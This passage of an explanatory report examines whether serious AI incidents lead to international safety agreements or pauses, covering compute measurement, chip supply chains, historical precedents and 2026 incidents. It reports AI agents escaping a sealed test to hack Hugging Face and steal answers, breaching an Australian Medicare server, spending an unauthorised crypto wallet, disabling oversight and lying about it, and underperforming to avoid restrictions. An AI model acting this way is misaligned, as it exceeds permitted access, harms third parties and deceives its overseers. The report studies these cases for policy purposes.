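# International agreements after a serious AI incident: safety standards, development pauses and secret continuation

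## Background: frontier AI, incidents and pauses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. One such system can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and converse in many languages, whereas earlier AI programs mostly did a single job. A handful of companies in the United States and China build almost all of these systems. International agreements about this work would commit governments to common safety rules or to a pause, which is a halt to specified development with stated conditions for ending it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments may want such agreements if the risks become more apparent. A serious AI accident could suddenly make them apparent, but it could also convince a government that it must secretly get ahead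 of its rivals.

### How developers build a frontier system

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of AI development. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, often by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They then add filters, tools and an interface, and release the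 system.

Running a trained model, known as inference, requires additional computation for each question. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when given more computation for those steps. A model can therefore become more capable after its training has ended, and a rule that covers only training would miss those gains.

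The field's word for all this computing work is compute. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate the compute behind a training run with a simple product:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × time

The second term is the peak speed in the manufacturer's documentation, which depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Chips never reach that peak, because they spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or for other chips. The third term corrects for this by giving the fraction of peak speed they achieve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts it at 30 to 50% for large runs. Time is the length of the run in seconds.

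The largest AI training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. A run of that size would take 29 days on 100,000 chips working at 40% of capacity, if each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The same run would take nine and a half months on 10,000 chips and nearly 8,000 years on one. Developers put the chips together in large data centres because they have to exchange data constantly during training, far more than when they are used only to answer questions.

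Another way to calculate the same total is to multiply the number of connections in the model by the number of training examples, the number of passes through them, and six. An inspector who knew both the hardware and the model could compare the two results.

Three of the four terms in the hardware formula have grown steadily. In Epoch AI's trend data, chip speed grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, the number of chips by 1.7 and the length of training runs by 1.5. Total training compute grows a little over fourfold a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate growth closer to fivefold for the biggest models. They add that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. This makes it difficult to write a fixed compute limit into a treaty, because the same number of operations produces a more capable system every year.

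Large training runs account for only part of AI chip use. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A pause only on large training runs would therefore leave much of the hardware in use.

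### Who controls the chips and the laboratories

The chips come through a narrow supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips, and Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. Each holds 80% or more of the world market for its step, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Outsiders can find, count and withhold chips in a way that nobody can with algorithms. That is a large part of why most of the treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) use compute as their measure.

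American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The UN panel's figures are 75% for the United States and 15% for China, but they cover only the 500 largest known computing clusters and are based on location rather than ownership. Epoch AI's figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, so the share available to China is higher, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

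The leading American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, each used the equivalent of between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world then had about 16 million in operation, so the frontier laboratories used a minority of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, so a government could also question those companies about how the chips are used. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance.

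In mid-November 2026 the US government tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres outside China, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped all shipments of powerful AI chips to China. That decision put a licensing deal between Washington and Beijing in doubt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent and Alibaba have since warned of delays (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, 2026). China is pushing harder for chips of its own, and Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia in 2025 as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

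### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers now use AI to build AI. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. On a standard internal test, which asks a model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system, Claude's speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In one safety research project, two researchers took a week to close 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best attainable one. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, over 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

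The end point of this trend would be an AI system that designs its own successor without human help, known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and may never do so. But the pace of development becomes a safety concern well before then. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, the time between generations shrinks faster than the time people need to test a model, find out why it misbehaves and agree on rules for it. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. The company also fears that the rare faults in today's models could multiply from one generation to the next, while people understand them less and less, until nobody can control the systems. And if AI progress speeds up further progress, a developer that is a few months ahead could become impossible for rivals to catch.

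Some researchers are sceptical. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern and that things might or might not speed up. Anthropic concedes that making models larger may not give them good judgement about which research to pursue, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow everything down. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, specialist forecasters gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Those estimates predate the results above. The case for worrying about pace doesn't depend on AI doing all of the research. If people keep choosing every research direction and AI does the rest, each researcher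 still gets far more done than before.

### Triggers and responses

A triggering incident, which many writers call a "warning shot", is an event or finding that makes a larger future danger credible to governments. It may be actual harm, a near miss or an alarming test result, and each supports different conclusions.

Incidents that cause actual harm are the hardest to dismiss, but they often involve a different danger from the one that worries people most. The UN panel links chatbots that flatter their users' beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. Governments can learn a good deal about chatbots from those deaths, but very little about whether an AI system could escape human control.

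In a near miss, something goes wrong but people stop it in time. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) might break out of its test environment and start copying itself before staff shut it down. People can then disagree about whether safeguards or luck prevented the harm, depending on how worried they already were about AI.

Alarming test results come earliest, before anything has happened outside a laboratory. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of flaws in supposedly secure software (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). However, Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher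 Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology does not show that it could help a novice build a weapon. He would prefer trials with real novices, designed from the start to convince policymakers. Failed tests have also become less reassuring, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions.

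Governments can respond to a serious AI incident by agreeing on shared standards, agreeing on a pause, or building faster, openly or in secret. Under shared standards, development continues but everyone follows the same rules on testing, security and warning one another of incidents. Governments may build faster because an incident that shows AI is dangerous usually also shows that it is powerful. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a somewhat different set of possibilities: a worldwide halt, a US national project that races for control of the technology, a "light-touch" continuation of something like the present, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They consider all but the halt unacceptably dangerous, but admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve. Governments could also mix responses, for example by adopting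 common standards while still racing, or by joining a pause while secretly continuing a project.

### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and their view of AI is among the most pessimistic. They think developers are on course to build systems far more capable than people without knowing how to control them, and that the likely result is human extinction. They also see risks of misuse by terrorists, war between great powers and permanent dictatorship.

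Bengio and colleagues break the loss-of-control argument into three separate conditions. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position from which it could do damage. Training can create the tendency to undermine control by accidentally instilling the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. There is also some laboratory evidence of worse behaviour. After researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so.

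Doubters answer that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. They can point out that the worrying results come from contrived settings, and that the models in them usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues themselves judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents lost their way in long tasks. That reassurance has since weakened. By June METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, had found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours. There is still little evidence on whether a system would use such an ability against its operators. When the UN panel released its report, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said in a statement published by the United Nations (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will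 not cause catastrophic harm. Experts who agree that there is no guarantee still differ enormously on how likely such harm is.

Governments have to decide how to handle frontier AI before experts agree on its risks. They may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but waiting for proof may leave them too late to prevent harm. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and in July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act together "and without delay". A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely can reasonably object that tight limits would mean giving up medical advances, economic growth and perhaps military standing in the near future to avert a harm whose timing nobody can predict.

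### Why one country's rules may not be enough

Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why researchers look beyond national law. The hardware supply chain crosses borders, so checking who has which chips takes more than one government. The harms also cross borders. Finally, a country that regulates alone may neglect safety because it fears that its rivals will use the time to overtake it. Anthropic makes the same point about companies, saying that one laboratory could stop tomorrow but this would mostly change who is in front. Goldstein argues that a global pause is out of reach without China, which he complains Anthropic's analysis never mentions.

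AI capabilities can also spread beyond the reach of national rules. Some developers publish their models' weights, and no government can recall them afterwards. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, to gain part of the stronger model's ability without paying for the original research. In some cases, this takes as few as 1,000 examples.

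Scher and Thiergart think the United States might be able to govern frontier AI by domestic law, though only in the short term, if it kept its lead through strong export controls on chips and very good protection of model weights. It would then not have to fear that others would build the same systems elsewhere. The American measures of November 2026 are a step towards this, but restricted chips have been getting past the export controls for years. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 alone.

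## How an incident leads to international action, or fails to

An accident can shock a government without changing its policy. After interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, the political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a major change becomes possible only when three conditions coincide. People in power must see a problem they can no longer ignore. Specialists must have a workable solution ready, because officials rarely have time to invent one in a crisis. The politics must also be favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a powerful interest group has changed sides.

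When a problem, a solution and favorable politics come together, a policy window opens, usually for a short time, and somebody has to use it. Kingdon calls such people policy entrepreneurs. They have often promoted the same solution for years, and they attach it to whatever problem has just caught the public's attention. An incident supplies the problem but does much less to supply a solution or favorable politics.

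The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a window of this kind. The chatbot had 100 million users within two months, and politicians who had never thought about AI now had to. European lawmakers amended their draft AI Act, and several countries founded AI safety institutes. International action was much weaker. The governments that met at Bletchley Park a year later signed only a non-binding declaration.

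Kingdon studied one country's domestic politics, but a treaty needs several governments to act at once. Ben Norman, who writes on AI governance, draws on past cases to identify five conditions that must also be in place for a disaster to produce an international agreement. Countries need an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring them together and draft a text. They also need unambiguous evidence of what caused the harm. The harm should cross borders, so that more than one government has a stake in preventing a repeat. Political incentives should favour cooperation, or at least not block it. A technical or legal solution should be ready to use.

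### Five earlier cases

The table gives rough scores for five well-known cases. Some of the scores are open to argument.

| Event | Existing institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Favourable politics | Ready solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly domestic | Voluntary inspections |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Binding protocol in 1987 |
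| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Two binding conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Partly | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Binding agreement in 2025, with weak enforcement |

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Foreign governments studied the accident closely, and France and the Netherlands sent observers, but nobody pressed for a treaty. The accident had not harmed any other country, and American regulators could fix the faults on their own.

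The accident still had international effects. In December 1979 the American nuclear industry founded an institute whose staff inspected its members' plants and compared their performance. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body affiliated with the United Nations, began offering safety reviews to any country that asked. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world set up an association modelled on the American institute.

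Chernobyl's reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across much of Europe. Soviet officials kept quiet until workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation two days later, and gave a full account only in late August. By then, experts at the IAEA were drafting two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The agency's member states adopted both on 26 September.

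Five months is very fast for a treaty. Governments took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The IAEA had two advantages over a new body. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. But the conventions only obliged countries to warn and help one another, and left each of them free to run its reactors as it liked. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety itself until 1994.

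In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland hypothesized that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually ratified. Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances relative to 1990.

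Much of the work behind the ozone treaty came before the discovery of the hole was published. The UN's environment programme had already brokered a framework convention, which governments adopted two months before the British team published its finding. DuPont, the leading CFC producer, saw prospects for substitutes and moved from opposing limits to supporting them. The Reagan administration, otherwise hostile to regulation, backed a strong treaty. The case also fits one of Norman's conditions badly, because governments signed while scientists were still flying aircraft through the Antarctic atmosphere to establish what had caused the hole. Negotiators acted on a good theory and an alarming observation, before anyone had proven the link between the two.

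The meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA was an experienced institution and the cause of the accident was clear, yet the agency's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. When Switzerland later proposed strengthening the convention on reactor safety, the parties settled in 2015 for a non-binding declaration. The harm fell almost entirely on Japan. Countries had also had a duty to warn their neighbours since 1986, which closed the obvious gap in international law, so any new treaty would have had to regulate how countries run their own plants. Some governments acted alone. Germany, for example, decided within months to give up nuclear power.

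COVID-19 did far more damage than the other four together, and the resulting agreement took the longest to reach. Member states of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025. The organisation has no power to enforce it, the United States stayed out, and negotiators left open how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens. Two earlier outbreaks had served as warnings. Governments revised the existing health regulations after SARS in 2003 and mostly called for better coordination after Ebola in 2014. During the pandemic, rich countries bought up vaccines for their own populations, while the United States and China argued about where the virus had come from. Scientists shared genetic data quickly throughout, but political incentives discouraged governments from cooperating, even though the World Health Organization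 already existed and the harm was worldwide.

### What five cases cannot show

Five cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter most or whether any of them is necessary, because conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 32 ways. Norman chose the cases partly because writers on AI governance often mention them, and they mention them because something memorable happened, so disasters that governments quietly ignored are missing. Anyone who scores the cases also knows how each one ended, which makes it tempting to find "favourable politics" wherever there was a treaty.

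The cases are also not independent. Nuclear operators responded to Chernobyl with a type of institution that Americans had designed after Three Mile Island, and the Chernobyl conventions already existed when the Fukushima accident happened. The response to a later incident may be weak because countries had already made the easy agreements after an earlier one.

Other historical cases do not fit the five conditions. The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty came before any disaster in Antarctica or space. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline by June 1963 and signed a limited nuclear test ban that August, although they were bitter rivals and had no standing institution to draft the texts. The crisis had frightened them both. This may be a better precedent for AI than the ozone layer, because the two countries that matter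 most for AI are also rivals. Norman calls the conditions a rough map and does not offer them as a way to predict anything. They are most useful as a list of what to look for in 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to the calls of 12 September

The first big alarm of 2026 was a test result showing Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, which led Anthropic to hold the model back in April. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the US government restricted some frontier systems over the summer and released others selectively, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. These were national measures against particular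 products, and the US government could take them without consulting anyone.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were misbehaving, mostly without anyone outside the company knowing. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

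The case that became famous happened in July, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a cybersecurity test inside a sealed environment. They found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in order to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

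On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" AI development, so that the option would exist, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

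Interest in the Hugging Face attack then faded and came back. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate over six days in July and August. According to the newsletter Platformer, their 91-page report caused new alarm within hours. On 4 September outside researchers revealed that they had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The following week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning of catastrophe.

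On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed it within about an hour, OpenAI's Sam Altman at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at seven in the evening. Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety reviewers with lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

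### The Medicare breach

Australia provides the best documented case of an AI incident passing from a company to a foreign government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, then read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

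OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, using an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

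Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl within two days, while the Soviet Union was still hiding the accident. No comparable instrument existed to detect the intrusion in this case, and the Australian agency had not noticed it in nearly three months. Without OpenAI's review and email, Australia might never have found out. The company was willing and the government friendly, but they still lost a good deal of time between them.

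The Australian government responded quickly at home once the breach became public. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents promptly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. It remains unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

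### What the incidents caused

A good part of this was already under way before the Hugging Face attack, so the order of events is not a simple chain of cause and effect. Anthropic published its warning about AI that builds AI in June, before the attack. Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. By early June, members of Congress were preparing a federal safety bill with a role for outside verifiers, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Several American states had passed frontier AI laws. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three of those laws called on the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei's September essay came eight days later.

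These were Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, who already had solutions, and the Hugging Face attack gave them a problem to apply them to. Amodei gives the attack and the faster pace of AI progress since the summer as his two reasons for calling for a slowdown. When Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey congressman, backed the employees' statement in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, he cited escapes by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI created its public page of incidents because of the attack, and the page is the clearest example of something that would probably not exist otherwise.

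Four rival companies spoke up on the same Saturday, weeks after the attack, and the attack alone does not explain why. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) attributes that week's public debate mainly to the Anthropic researcher's resignation. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were urging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on the most advanced systems. Calling for moderate limits may have been the companies' best way to avoid harsh ones.

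The Medicare breach can't have prompted the July statement or Amodei's essay, since it was not yet public. Its effect on diplomacy is less clear. On 21 September more than 20 leaders issued a joint statement urging greater oversight of AI, as The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reports. The public had not yet heard of the breach, so the statement was not a response to an outcry. But Albanese, one of the signatories, may well have known, since the prime minister's office had been told a couple of days earlier. The day after the announcement, Albanese told the UN that countries had to tackle problems like AI together. In Australia, too, the breach mostly accelerated an existing trend, since The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) dates the country's tougher line to before the breach came to light. The demands for rapid notification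 and criminal liability are easier to attribute to the breach, because they address what went wrong in it.

### The five conditions in 2026

By the end of September, the year's incidents had produced statements, promises and national plans, but no binding treaty. Of the items on Norman's list, the incidents do best on attribution, or establishing who was responsible, which Norman had expected to be a serious obstacle. If an AI system disrupted a financial market, people could argue for years over whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or somebody who misused it. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI had kept records of what its agents did, so it could itself confirm that they were responsible. An attacker using a stolen or freely downloadable model would leave no such records.

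Identifying which agent did something also does not explain why it did it. Forlini cites Yoshua Bengio's suggestion that automated grading programs had rewarded cheating in earlier training, which would have made later cheating more likely. OpenAI has since improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and tests. The incidents alone do not show whether poor grading is the whole explanation, which one company could fix, or whether capable agents tend to pick up such habits however their developers train them. If they do, every developer has the problem, and the case for an international rule is much stronger.

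The harm crossed borders but was slight. An American company's agent entered an Australian government server, and other agents wrote to a German wiki. Albanese called the Medicare breach completely unacceptable but conceded that its direct implications were minor. Nobody had to leave home, whereas hundreds of thousands did after Chernobyl. Amodei argues by extrapolation that a swarm with the same disregard for its instructions and greater abilities could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. If a government doubts this forecast, its only reasons to act are some leaked statistics and a stolen answer key.

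The institutions that would respond to a serious AI incident are weak. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA in 1986, which had technical experts and treaty drafters and counted the rival powers among its members. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out that outside safety testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Three people carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack in six days, with OpenAI's permission. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. It published its own framework on 16 September.

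Governments could already adopt a duty to report incidents quickly, since it resembles the 1986 notification convention, and Washington and Beijing could set up an incident channel. Embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Slowing down the whole frontier would be harder, and *Pacing the Frontier* says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it. Negotiators in 1987 could specify which chemicals to cut and by how much, but nobody can yet specify equivalent limits on automated AI research with any confidence that other countries could check them.

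Politics is the most divided of the five. In the United States, Congress and the companies moved towards regulation as the election approached. But The Queenslander's *Albanese at odds with Trump on calls to slow down AI* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump rebuffed concerns about AI at the UN while Albanese argued for curbs. Berkowitz found no comparable moment of doubt in China. Without China, the United States can slow down only so far. Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. For the same reason, Anthropic's policy chief paired the call for pacing with a demand to block sales of advanced chips to China. This may protect the American lead, but it is an awkward way to start negotiating with Beijing.

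By these measures 2026 looks more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. There was a great deal of attention, some useful national reform, and new practices that other countries might copy later. The comparison is encouraging if those practices have time to spread before a larger incident. Chernobyl came seven years after Three Mile Island, but at the present speed of AI development the gap may be shorter.

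### How an incident can fail or backfire

The easiest way to keep an incident from leading to action is to blame it on one company. All 19 cases on OpenAI's page are its own, which makes it look worse than its competitors, but it is also the company that set up the page. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and urges every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, though competitors have obvious reasons not to. The companies hold the best evidence of dangerous behaviour and have the most to lose from releasing it, so they will disclose less if the public punishes them for it. OpenAI's silence about the wiki shows how easily a company can decide that an episode doesn't need a separate disclosure.

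Countries reached agreement after Chernobyl even though Western engineers could point out that they would never have built a reactor of that Soviet design. The conventions covered warning and assistance, which every country with a reactor might need. A similar agreement on AI incidents could also avoid the question of blame, but a limit on development could not, because its supporters have to show that the danger is general and not confined to one developer's system.

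People may also get used to incidents. OpenAI released six reports in September and four more in October, and each was a little less surprising than the one before. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people who saw a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter perceived a greater impact from climate change than people who saw its temperature as a gradual curve. Nobody knows how well this carries over to AI, but it suggests that visibly crossing a threshold will alarm people more than adding another incident to a list. OpenAI's safety policies define such a threshold, a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development. Nolan reports that several outside experts think the Hugging Face attack may have crossed it, and that OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. If only the company can declare the threshold crossed, it does little to stop people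 from getting used to incidents below it.

Dependence is another obstacle, because the more a company or country relies on a system, the more attractive a patch becomes compared with a halt. Anthropic's engineers now depend on Claude for most of their code. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, speaks of a potential market of $30 trillion. OpenAI's changes to its grading and internet access are patches of this kind. They may be good ones, but the people who judge whether a patch suffices are usually those who would lose the most from a halt. Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace for this reason.

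Suspicion of whoever gives the warning can do similar damage. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, people would know it was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season operation. Neither accusation bears on whether the danger is real, and a company can profit from a rule that is also a good idea. DuPont had a commercial interest in the CFC treaty, and that interest helped the treaty along. Suspicion becomes a problem when it is strong enough to split the coalition that would have to pass the rule.

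An incident can also make a dangerous technology more attractive. The Hugging Face attack demonstrated that AI agents could find an unknown flaw, escape a sealed environment and break into a well-defended company without anyone telling them to. Safety researchers correctly read this as evidence of poor control, but unlike Chernobyl or the ozone hole, the attack also revealed a capability that an intelligence agency may want before its rivals have it. Public alarm gives a government that wants the capability a reason to keep its own programme secret.

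### Do the first 72 hours decide?

Some advocates of preparing for AI warning shots claim that the first 48 to 72 hours largely determine how people understand an event. They argue that the leading media settle in that time on treating it either as one bad model or as a symptom of how the whole industry works. They therefore advise having explanations, experts and policy proposals ready before anything happens.

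Work by communications researchers such as Robert Entman and Shanto Iyengar supports part of the claim. In Iyengar's experiments, framing affected whom television viewers blamed. Those who saw a story about an individual case tended to hold individuals responsible, while those who saw the same issue presented as a general trend more often blamed society or the government. But comparing two versions of a news story does not measure how long a frame lasts or whether a later one can replace it.

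The events of 2026 count against a strict version of the claim. When the attack on Hugging Face became public in July, many people took it for an embarrassing security failure at one company. The METR and Redwood report, published on 26 August, described agents cooperating as a group and attacking targets unrelated to their task, and Amodei relied on this account in September. The discovery of the wiki posts then changed the story again by adding an earlier incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. In a statement quoted by Engadget, the company said it had reported other early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways and had considered the wiki incident similar to those. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks, so its first 72 hours passed without public debate, which began more than three months after the event.

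The older cases are similar. The Soviet Union spent the first days after Chernobyl denying that much had happened, but its account did not last. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed after the pandemic. These cases don't prove that early framing is harmless, because nobody can know how governments would have reacted to the Hugging Face attack if the August findings had been available in July. Preparation is still worthwhile. Australia had a UN speech scheduled for the day after its announcement, and Albanese used it. But a credible investigation can reopen a question weeks after news coverage has faded, so access for investigators is at least as valuable as a press release written in advance.

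## The first agreements: incident warnings and shared safety standards

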